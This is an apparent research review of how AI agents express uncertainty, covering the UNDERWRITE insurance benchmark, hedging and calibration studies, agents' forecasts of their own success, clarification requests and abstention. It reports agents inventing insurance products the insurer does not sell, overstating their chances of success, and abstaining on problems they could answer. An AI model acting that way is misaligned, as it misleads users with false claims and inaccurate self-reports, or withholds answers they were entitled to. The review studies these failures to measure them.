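For deductibles, policy limits and small business eligibility, an "I do not know" response is almost uncorrelated with whether the agent got the answer right. The strongest correlation, −0.29 for industry classification, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in correctness. Classification is also the only type of task in which runs with more steps tended to go wrong. Unanswerable questions may be more common in long conversations where the agent is already struggling, which would make them a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

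Some agents asked the user for help when they should have queried the database. In one task, GPT-5 Nano wrote more than 7,000 tokens, questioned the underwriter, made no tool calls and reached the wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the same task with one tool call and fewer than 400 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to return to the user after each tool result, sometimes with questions the user could not answer, while Sonnet 4.5 more often combined several results first. These examples fit the idea that unanswerable questions are a sign of poor information gathering, but the weak correlations suggest that this pattern explains only a small part of the errors.

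### The narrow hallucination measure

UNDERWRITE counts a claim as a hallucination only if it refers to an insurance product that the fictional insurer does not offer, such as equipment breakdown cover. The insurer sells property, general liability, car, workers' compensation and cyber insurance, and a combined policy for business owners. A detector model lists every insurance product in the agent's answer and flags any outside this range. The researchers had tried a general-purpose detector, but it flagged too much, including ordinary reasoning mistakes. The narrower detector was more than 95% accurate on a small set of examples labelled by an expert.

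This measure does not count invented deductibles, misquoted guidelines or false statements about the applicant. The detector has no instructions about hedges, so an agent that wrote "you might ask about equipment breakdown cover, though I could not find it in the guidelines" would probably receive the same mark as one that presented the product as a standard offer. The measure depends on whether the product is supported, not on how confident the agent sounds, so it cannot show whether agents sounded more doubtful when they invented a product.

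The smaller OpenAI models did worst. GPT-5 Mini named an unsupported product in up to 19% of its completed runs. When the task was to recommend products, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named unsupported ones 58% to 66% of the time. Every unsupported product was common in the insurance industry, which suggests that the models were relying on general knowledge from training instead of the company's guidelines. These errors sometimes led the agents to ask the underwriter for details that mattered only to a policy the company didn't sell.

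However, models that hallucinated more did not always ask more unanswerable questions. GPT-5 Mini had one of the highest rates of invented products but asked only 0.27 unanswerable questions per run, fewer than Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 Nano had high rates of both.

The paper's clearest link between hallucination and accuracy is in product recommendations, where the correlation between invented products and correctness was −0.38. Some link is expected, because recommending a product that the company doesn't sell is itself a mistake. The grading may have made the link weaker than expected. Snorkel AI wrote in 2025 that its judge did not penalize irrelevant information, so an answer with all the right products and one invented extra might still have passed.

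Agents solved fewer tasks when the company's rules differed from what a model would expect. Dsouza and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each task with its reference answer, but without the guidelines or database, and asked them to rate how surprising the answer was. Haiku 4.5 solved nearly all of the least surprising tasks and 66% of the most surprising ones, while Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. The paper does not report whether any agent expressed more doubt or checked the guidelines more often on the surprising tasks, as an agent that recognized the limits of its general knowledge would.

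### Does accuracy go with "robustness to uncertainty"?

In an appendix, Dsouza and colleagues conclude that accuracy is associated with low hallucination rates and with "robustness to uncertainty" and tool errors. They base this on the three most accurate models, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All three rarely invented products, but they made tool errors in 20% to 40% of conversations and gave uncertain replies at varying rates, which the researchers call "substantial".

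Results from three models chosen for their accuracy can't establish that robustness correlates with accuracy, because less accurate models might cope with "I do not know" just as well. The appendix also doesn't define robustness. It most naturally means that an agent still reaches the right answer after the user replies "I do not know." There is some indirect support for this reading, since a model that often receives that reply but rarely fails overall must be getting many of those runs right.

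The published averages don't show how many runs with unanswerable questions ended in a correct answer. Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.28 implies 84 such questions over 300 runs, and its score implies 29 wrong answers. If the 84 questions came in 84 different runs, at least 55 of those runs ended in a correct answer. If they all came in the 29 failed runs, about three in each, none did. The paper's description of the rate as substantial makes the second case unlikely, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for the runs with unanswerable questions.

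A direct measure would compare the two kinds of run for each model:

$$\Delta = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no unanswered question}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{at least one}) .$$

A model that is right in 92% of runs where the underwriter can answer everything and in 90% of the others has a $\Delta$ of 2 points, so the missing answers barely affect its accuracy. A model that falls from 60% to 20% has a $\Delta$ of 40 points. The claim would hold if more accurate models had a smaller $\Delta$. *SnorkelUnderwrite*, Snorkel AI's public results page for the benchmark, links to a dataset of conversation traces, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison for at least some models.

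This comparison would still have a flaw, because difficult tasks probably prompt both more questions and more errors. An experiment could avoid this by running every task twice, once with a normal underwriter and once with an underwriter who cannot supply a fact that the agent needs but can also find in the database. Other tasks could make that fact unavailable everywhere. The agent should then tell the underwriter what is missing, but UNDERWRITE's grader would mark that response as a failure because it does not match the reference answer. The benchmark therefore cannot measure whether agents decline when they should.

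In the paper, the number of tool errors in a run correlated only weakly with whether the answer was correct (0.01 to 0.26). The recovery rate, or how often an agent followed a failed call with a successful call to the same tool, correlated more strongly (0.41 to 0.84). This does not prove that recovery causes success, since better models may both recover more often and answer better. But a similar measure for unanswered questions would be far more informative than a count of them, because it would record what the agent did next: whether it looked the fact up, asked for something the underwriter did know, told the underwriter about the gap, or guessed.

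Inconsistency across repeated runs is another sign of uncertainty, but the benchmark does not use it as one. When Dsouza and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 up to four times and counted a task as solved only if every attempt succeeded, correctness fell by roughly 20%, so on some tasks the same model was right in one run and wrong in another. Researchers could check whether the agents' messages sounded less certain on those tasks.

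### Newer models and a harder version

Snorkel AI has since tested newer models but has published only their accuracy. On the SnorkelUnderwrite results page, now archived, GPT-5.4 leads with 91%, barely above Sonnet 4.5's score in the paper. Differences near the top are hard to interpret because the judge's ratings differed from those of human annotators on 5.5% of a sample of 200 conversations. The page also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.3%, well below the 72.7% in the paper, and does not explain the difference. Substituting that score would move the correlation across the 13 models from −0.23 to −0.37.

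A successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, is much harder. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* describes it as a test of underwriting decisions from "incomplete, distributed evidence" and lists Grok 4.7 first at 30.5%, followed by GLM 5.3 at 30.4%. The tasks differ from those in the original benchmark, so these scores do not mean that newer models have become worse at underwriting. The benchmark is proprietary, and the listing gives no figures for hallucinations or unanswerable questions.

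Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows*, published in August 2026, describes a larger insurance simulation with 2,000 tasks, 47 tools and seven kinds of simulated user. Its graders check whether the agent gathered the required evidence as well as whether its decision was correct. In one example, a 23-year-old with a clean driving record applies for car insurance, and a company rule requires a manager to approve any driver under 25. An agent that refers the case without looking up the driver's record or the rule could reach the right decision by luck but would fail the evidence check. The simulation could distinguish careful questioning from lucky guesses, but Snorkel AI has so far reported only how much a model improved after training in it.

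## How often do models hedge in words, and are the hedged answers the wrong ones?

Models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones, but most of their wrong answers contain no hedge at all. The clearest figures come from *Wrong with Confidence*, which recorded how models worded their answers, while UNDERWRITE did not. In this and the other studies of hedging words described here, models answered single questions without tools. In the studies of agents, researchers asked the agents to state their confidence as a percentage, so the results don't show how often agents would hedge without being asked.

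### Hedges that nobody asked for

*Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each received 142 factual questions, 78 general and 64 specialist. The instructions were to answer "accurately and concisely" and did not mention doubt. Every question had a complete version and one that left out its subject. For example, a question that named Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

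Two raters put each answer into one of three classes. "Hedged" answers contained wording such as "I think" or "might". "Qualified" answers either contained words such as "likely" or "generally" or were plain statements with no marker of doubt. "Assertive" answers used words such as "definitely". An answer containing "likely" was thus counted as unhedged, and a looser rule would have given higher hedging rates. The raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. This shows that they applied the same rule, though users might draw the line elsewhere.

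The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time and an unhedged one 40.2% of the time. Together, these figures imply the following counts for every 100 answers:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Not hedged | 33 | 50 | 83 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

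Suppose a user checks only the hedged answers, 17 out of 100. The user finds 11 errors, whereas 17 answers picked at random would contain seven or eight. But 33 of the 83 answers the user accepts are also wrong, an error rate of 40%, which is only slightly better than the 44% among all answers. A hedge from these models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is very little evidence that the answer is correct.

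The AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer shows more doubt than a right one, was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Dividing the answers into just hedged and unhedged gives 0.57, so the separate class for assertive wording did not improve the AUROC.

Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice the rate of its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B. The other three models hedged between 18% and 29% of theirs. The study does not report how often each model hedged its right answers, so Gemma 4 may have been better at hedging the answers it got wrong, or it may have hedged more often overall.

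The value of a hedge also depends on how often a model is wrong. Many of the questions were hard, and 14 referred to answer options that the models could not see. If a model with the same hedging rates were wrong only 10% of the time, about 80% of its hedged answers would be right. Its users would have reason to ignore the hedges, even though they would distinguish right answers from wrong ones just as well.

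When a question lacked its subject, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. The share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that chance could explain, while the share of right answers that were hedged doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. If anything, hedging was a slightly less reliable sign of a wrong answer when the models had to guess the subject. The models named the subject they had assumed, or pointed out that one was missing, in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

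After checking the labels, the researchers reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, which changed some of these results. Both raters had marked many requests for missing information as wrong answers. Counting replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as errors could have made hedging look like a better sign of a wrong answer than it was.

### Hedges that the prompt asked for

An earlier comparison seems to contradict these results. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. They measured each model's confidence by the percentage it stated, by the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and by the hedges in its reply, which a second model converted into a score. On average, the hedges worked best, improving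 on the next-best method by roughly 10% in both calibration and AUROC.

Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies. Tao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.747 for its hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, it hedged only 19% of its wrong answers. Even if it had never hedged a right answer, dividing its answers into hedged and unhedged would have given an AUROC of at most 0.60.

The instructions explain at least part of this difference. Tao and colleagues told each model to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer" if it was uncertain. They also asked for a short step-by-step explanation, which gave the judge more text to read, and let the judge give any score between 0 and 1 instead of choosing from three classes. The two studies are compatible because one measured the doubt that models volunteer and the other measured the doubt they express when told to. Kim and colleagues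 found that giving models the option of saying "I don't know" can have a large effect by itself. But neither hedging study tried both kinds of instruction on the same questions, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the instruction to hedge.

The advantage of hedges over stated percentages is also less general than the average suggests, as some of the models show:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, hedges |
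|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14.8% | 0.504 | 0.683 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.1% | 0.525 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 0.718 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.6% | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Hedges worked much better than stated percentages for the weak models, but for several of the strongest, percentages worked as well or slightly better. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often failed to follow the instructions and that the judge tended to score such replies as highly uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong. The judge's scores therefore reflected confused replies as well as hedges.

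The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have given lower scores to answers it recognized as wrong, although it was instructed to consider only how certain the reply sounded. It answers 79% of the same test questions correctly. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on artificial sentences about everyday events, such as whether someone would buy a new watch, where it had no knowledge of the truth. It ranked "highly likely" above "possible", but this check could not show whether its own knowledge influenced its scores on the exam.

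Disagreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question can be a better sign of a wrong answer than hedged wording or a stated confidence percentage. For Qwen3-32B, disagreement among ten further answers gave an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for hedges. Hedges did better for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, probably because the judge picked up so many confused replies.

### Do "perhaps" and "probably" keep their meaning?

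Users could learn more from a hedge if each word consistently signalled the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether this holds for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Its method allows a model's "perhaps" to differ from a human's, since an unusual meaning could still help users if it were consistent.

The researchers told the models to use at most one uncertainty word per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they generated more answers to the same question and had a judge count how many contradicted it. If three out of ten did, they gave the sentence a confidence of 70%. They then averaged the confidence of every sentence containing "perhaps" to get the confidence that goes with "perhaps" for that model and set of questions. This average can still be high when the model is consistently wrong.

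Within one set of questions, the confidence behind each word was fairly stable. A word's average predicted the confidence behind new sentences that used it with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. A user who had learned how much to trust a "probably" from GPT-5 on one kind of question could be badly misled on another.

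For most models, the order of the words looks more dependable than their exact levels largely because the ranking includes sentences with no hedge as if they were one more word. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of words by confidence had an average correlation of 0.88 between different sets of questions, but only 0.27 when unhedged sentences were left out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though for the small Qwen3-1.7B it did not fall at all. So for most models, the presence of a hedge carries more information than the choice between "perhaps" and "probably", which gives some support to the simple division into hedged and unhedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence*.

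A model might choose the wrong word because it cannot gauge its own confidence, or because it cannot match words to numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) test for the second problem alone by supplying the numbers. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a drug reaction. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was.

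The calibration score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a model uses stronger words for higher numbers and lower when it leaves some of the words unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its choices closely matched the probability ranges that experts assign to the same phrases. On uncertainty, it scored 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. They did no better when given the summary statistics directly, so arithmetic was not the problem.

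The design probably makes the uncertainty results look worse than they are. For an event with a probability near one half, the simulated estimates had a standard deviation of about 2 to 7 percentage points. None of those spreads justifies "completely uncertain", yet a model lost marks if it never used the phrase. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Its success with likelihood is more useful because it suggests that a strong model can put a known probability into words, though outside such a test the model has to supply the probability itself.

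### Agents' predictions of their own success

For an agent, the natural quantity to predict is whether the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at step $t$ as

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t),$$

where $Y = 1$ means that the run ends in success and $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far. The paper rejects the alternative of asking whether the current step is correct, because several different actions may be right at the same point.

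*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured such predictions on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One agent tried to fix the code, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made its estimate before the work began in one version of the test and after reviewing the finished fix in another.

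| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved, and their predictions barely distinguished the tasks that succeeded from those that failed. Seeing the finished fix did not improve the predictions. One agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed. The AUROC figures are imprecise because Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, but the overconfidence is far too large for sampling error to explain.

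Agents in this test could also lose confidence during a run without getting better at predicting whether it would succeed. Kaddour and colleagues also asked them to estimate their chance of success partway through each run. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But it fell by similar amounts on successful and failed tasks. A system that called in a human whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted successful and failing runs at similar rates.

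A later study, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), finds that a stronger model is better calibrated. Agents estimated their chance of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the errors were 15, 24 and 41 points.

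Much of that advantage comes from the stronger model's higher success rate. Adding the overestimates to the success rates on the easier benchmark gives average predictions of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. Their actual success rates were 73%, 55% and 42%. The predictions were broadly similar, and GLM-5.2's was the closest to its actual success rate. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

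The same arithmetic affects any comparison of accuracy and calibration. If two models always state 90% confidence, the more accurate one will look better calibrated, even though neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. But more accurate models are not always better calibrated. In the results of Tao and colleagues, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, but the calibration error of their hedges was 0.097 for Grok 3 and 0.166 for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-235B, when set to reason before answering, was about 15 points less accurate than the leading models but had some of the best uncertainty scores on all three measures. Within the Qwen3 family, however, calibration generally improved with size.

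The newest models are also overconfident about their own work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up database software. The agents could usually test their work on cases provided with the task, but their final score depended on hidden cases. Of the 14 models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest (54.6%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (44.2%). On average, the models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by 21 points.

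Their scores were also 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, so an agent that trusted its own test results would have overestimated its score by about that much. Those results were still useful for comparing attempts. Choosing the best of eight attempts by its score on the provided cases gave about half the improvement that Cole and colleagues got by choosing with the hidden scores.

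These programming and engineering benchmarks are difficult, and *OWE-Bench* rejected tasks on which a leading agent came too close to the top score. Agents are probably less overconfident on routine work. Suvarna and colleagues found that all three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell 2 to 3 points more.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Agents can also be underconfident in a sound conclusion. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The examples come from FutureSearch, a company that tests forecasting agents, where expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the agent's worst predictions.

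In October 2025, the agent had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general-election turnout had historically been 1.22 times as high, and it multiplied the two to get 1.34 million. But it called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of only 25%. More than two million people voted. In another case, it identified how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution, cited a precedent and put the chance at 8%. The Council adopted a resolution that way a few weeks later.

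These forecasts were underconfident relative to the agent's own analysis, but an 8% forecast also expresses 92% confidence that the event will not happen. A calibration test would therefore treat it as a confident prediction that turned out wrong. Another of Schwarz's examples is hard to call cautious. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, and it fell by about 5%. Because the reviewers looked only at bad forecasts, the examples show that an agent's conclusion can be less confident than its reasoning, but not how often this happens. Schwarz calls such cases rare.

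In Kaddour and colleagues' study of programming agents, the predicted chance of success was below 30% in 11% of the predictions for successful tasks, and 70% or more in 62% of the predictions for failed tasks, across all models and methods. Underconfidence was therefore less common than overconfidence, at least on tasks where most attempts failed.

An overall accuracy score can hide both problems. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who picks the right side nine times out of ten but always gives 99% confidence scores about 0.098. An equally skilled forecaster who gives 90% scores 0.090, which is only slightly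 better, even though the first is wrong ten times as often as 99% confidence implies. Wang and colleagues therefore report the calibration error separately.

Agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 75% to every favoured outcome would also favour the wrong outcome a quarter of the time, so this result does not establish overconfidence.

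## Does hedging show that an agent has noticed an ambiguous request?

A hedge or a refusal is weak evidence that an agent has noticed an ambiguous request. A clarification request is better evidence, but only if the agent asks more often when a detail is missing than when the request is complete. A few agents make this distinction fairly reliably on some tasks. Many others hardly ever ask, or ask about complete requests almost as often as incomplete ones.

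An uncertain response would show that the agent had noticed the gap if it met four conditions:

- It becomes more common when someone removes a detail that the agent needs.
- It becomes less common when someone restores the detail.
- It names the missing detail.
- It stays equally common when only the wording of the prompt changes.

In the Berlin example, the agent should ask whether the traveller means the Linden or the Spree, and stop asking once the traveller names one. A question would not show that the agent had noticed the ambiguity if it was as general as "Could you tell me more about your trip?" or if the agent no longer asked it when the traveller wrote "reserve" instead of "book".

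The effects of removing and restoring a detail fit into one number, the asking gap:

$$G = P(\text{asks} \mid \text{detail missing}) - P(\text{asks} \mid \text{detail present}) .$$

Whether an agent notices ambiguity can be measured by the gap between how often it asks for clarification on ambiguous requests and on clear ones. The gap is zero for an agent that always asks, never asks or asks at random, and 100 percentage points for a perfect one. AgentAbstain's paired tasks follow the same logic. Hedges do poorly by this standard, since removing the subject of a question in *Wrong with Confidence* barely changed how often models hedged their wrong answers. UNDERWRITE never measured whether its agents noticed missing information in a request, so its claim about "robustness to uncertainty" does not show that they did. The best evidence comes from studies of when agents ask for clarification.

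### Coding tasks with the details removed

The closest match to the four-part test is *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested coding agents on 500 software issues, such as bug reports, that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each issue, leaving out details such as error messages and code. Each agent received either the short or the complete version, and the researchers recorded whether it asked a question in its first three turns.

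They also varied the instructions. The neutral version told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate version told it to check that it had all the information it needed before going ahead, and the strong version said that asking questions was critical to success. Each cell below gives the share of shortened issues on which the agent asked, followed by the share of complete ones.

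| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Sonnet 4 did best, with a gap of 48 points under the neutral instructions and 79 under the strong ones. Llama asked about complete issues as often as incomplete ones, so a user couldn't tell from its questions whether a detail was missing. Qwen3 Coder never asked. When the instructions didn't mention asking questions, the models almost never did.

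An instruction that encourages questions can reasonably make an agent ask more often, but the agent should still ask about incomplete issues more often than complete ones. Sonnet 4 maintained this gap. When encouragement went from moderate to strong for Sonnet 3.5, the only increase was in questions about complete issues. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as encouragement grew, and its gap fell from 39 points to 2. These instructions differ in meaning as well as wording, so the study does not show how rewording alone would affect the agents.

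The shortened issues probably made the gaps easy to spot. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague issues written by real users contain more technical detail than their synthetic issues. But an agent that read the code first and asked in its fourth turn would have counted as not asking.

The agents' questions also differed in how well they fit the issue. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about what they could not find. Haiku asked three questions from a fixed template regardless of the issue, and Llama asked general ones such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" DeepSeek-V2 often asked for implementation details that the user was unlikely to know. A template question may get useful information, but it does not show that the agent noticed something was missing. The researchers scored how much new information the replies contained, not whether each question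 named a detail they had removed.

### Showing a model its own conflicting answers

Some models have signs of doubt that they don't normally use. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collect several answers from a model and let it compare them before it replies. They call this belief-augmented generation, and it works as follows:

1. The system puts the user's question to the model ten times and keeps all ten answers.
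2. It shows the answers to the same model in a new prompt. The instructions tell the model to answer directly if they agree, ask the user if they reflect different meanings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts.
3. The model chooses one of these options, explains its choice and writes a reply. The user sees only the reply.
4. If the model asked a question, the user responds. In the extended version, the system then collects ten new answers and lets the model either answer or abstain.

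Baan and colleagues tested six models without tools on 1,832 Google search questions, with another model simulating the user. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and five small open-weight models from the OLMo and Qwen3 families. By default, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of the questions, although more than half were ambiguous.

With the best of three prompts for each model, the extended method raised attempted accuracy (accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer) by an average of 18.5 points over the default. Most of the gain in the Qwen3 models came from abstaining. The improvement therefore shows that models can use disagreement among their answers to avoid errors, but not that they recognize ambiguity.

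The method did little better than chance at identifying ambiguous questions. Between 55% and 64% of the questions that the models chose to clarify in the first round were ambiguous, depending on the model, while choosing at random would have given about 55%. (Baan and colleagues give 58.5% as the overall share of ambiguous questions, but that is too high to fit their own breakdown.) When Gemini received only the instructions and the three options, 77% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 64% when it also saw its ten sampled answers. It may simply have been more selective without them.

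A model's answers can disagree because the question has several meanings or because the model doesn't know the facts, and models sometimes mistook one cause for the other. When their answers named different actors for the same film character, some models invented adaptations of the film and asked which one the user meant. Such a question names a specific missing detail and looks like a good clarifying question, but the ambiguity it asks about doesn't exist.

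Restoring the detail reduced uncertainty, but by very different amounts across models. After the user replied, disagreement among new answers fell by 54% for Gemini, 14% to 20% for four of the other models and 1.7% for OLMo 3 7B. The smaller models often lacked the facts they needed even when the question was clear. Specifying the intended meaning from the start raised Gemini's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3 8B's only from 33.1% to 33.7%.

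### Separate scores for the request and the action

A user cannot tell from a low confidence score whether the agent finds the task hard or the request unclear. A shopping agent might be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the user forgot to give a size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent score the two kinds of doubt separately.

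At each step, the agent first rates its uncertainty about the request. A score of 0 means the request has one correct interpretation, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. Otherwise, it acts. It also rates its confidence that the action will help complete the task.

Matsnev tested whether hedging shows that an agent has noticed an ambiguous request, using five models and two sets of simulated tasks, one in an online shop and one in a household. Half of the tasks were incomplete. Incomplete shop requests lacked details such as colour, and incomplete household requests lacked the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instructions.

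The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of runs with a clarification request in which the task really was incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

On household tasks, separate scores gave an average F1 of 0.68. That was 73% higher than a prompt that elicited a single confidence score (0.39) and 36% higher than a version that also kept earlier scores in the agent's history (0.50). On shopping tasks, separate scores gave 0.46, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 for the other two.

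But an agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. By that comparison, the method was barely better than always asking in the household and worse in the shop. The F1 score gives no credit for staying silent when a request is complete. Matsnev's published scores imply the following asking rates, again with incomplete tasks first and complete ones second:

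| Model | Online shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% / 26% | 48% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% / 58% | 93% / 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% / 39% | 61% / 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% / 51% | 74% / 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% / 84% | 73% / 30% |

Each cell has at most 100 runs, so small differences mean little. In the household, all five models asked more often when a detail was missing, with gaps of 26 to 46 points. In the shop, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked more often when the request was complete, so a question from GPT-OSS-120B was a sign that nothing was missing. This may be because complete shopping requests list many features, and an agent that cannot find a matching product attributes the failure to the request. If so, the two scores did not really measure separate things, even though the prompt defined them separately.

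### When an extra answer option leads to abstention

Models may also abstain when the request has no gap. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems that listed some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem in the main test had an answer. On one set of 500 problems, GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% right. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the model chose it 69.4% of the time and got 23.2% right.

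DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on 42.4% and 38.6% of the same logic problems. Adding an "Unknown" option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect. On the logic problems, a random word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" worked almost as well as "Unknown". Ling and colleagues conclude that the models may be copying the form of abstention instead of expressing real doubt. Another explanation is that an unsure model treats any third option as a way to avoid choosing. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

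To find out whether the models could have answered, the researchers removed the extra option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. Across three models and two sets of problems, they got 66.1% right, whereas guessing would give 50%. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, and let $\alpha$ be the share of these problems on which it knows. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = 2 \times 0.661 - 1 \approx 0.32 .$$

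By this estimate, the model knew the answer in about a third of the cases where it abstained. This assumes that models either know or guess. A model could also reach 66% by leaning only slightly towards the right answer on many problems without being sure of any, and its abstentions would then express real doubt.

The most striking result is the weakest evidence that abstention is an artifact. When GPT-5.4-nano reran the problems it had declined in that set of 500, it got only 52.5% right, which is no better than chance. It was right about 76% of the time when it had answered despite the extra option, so it had mostly abstained on problems it could not solve. The evidence for an artifact is stronger in other combinations of model and problem set, where models got up to 83.4% of the declined problems right on the rerun.

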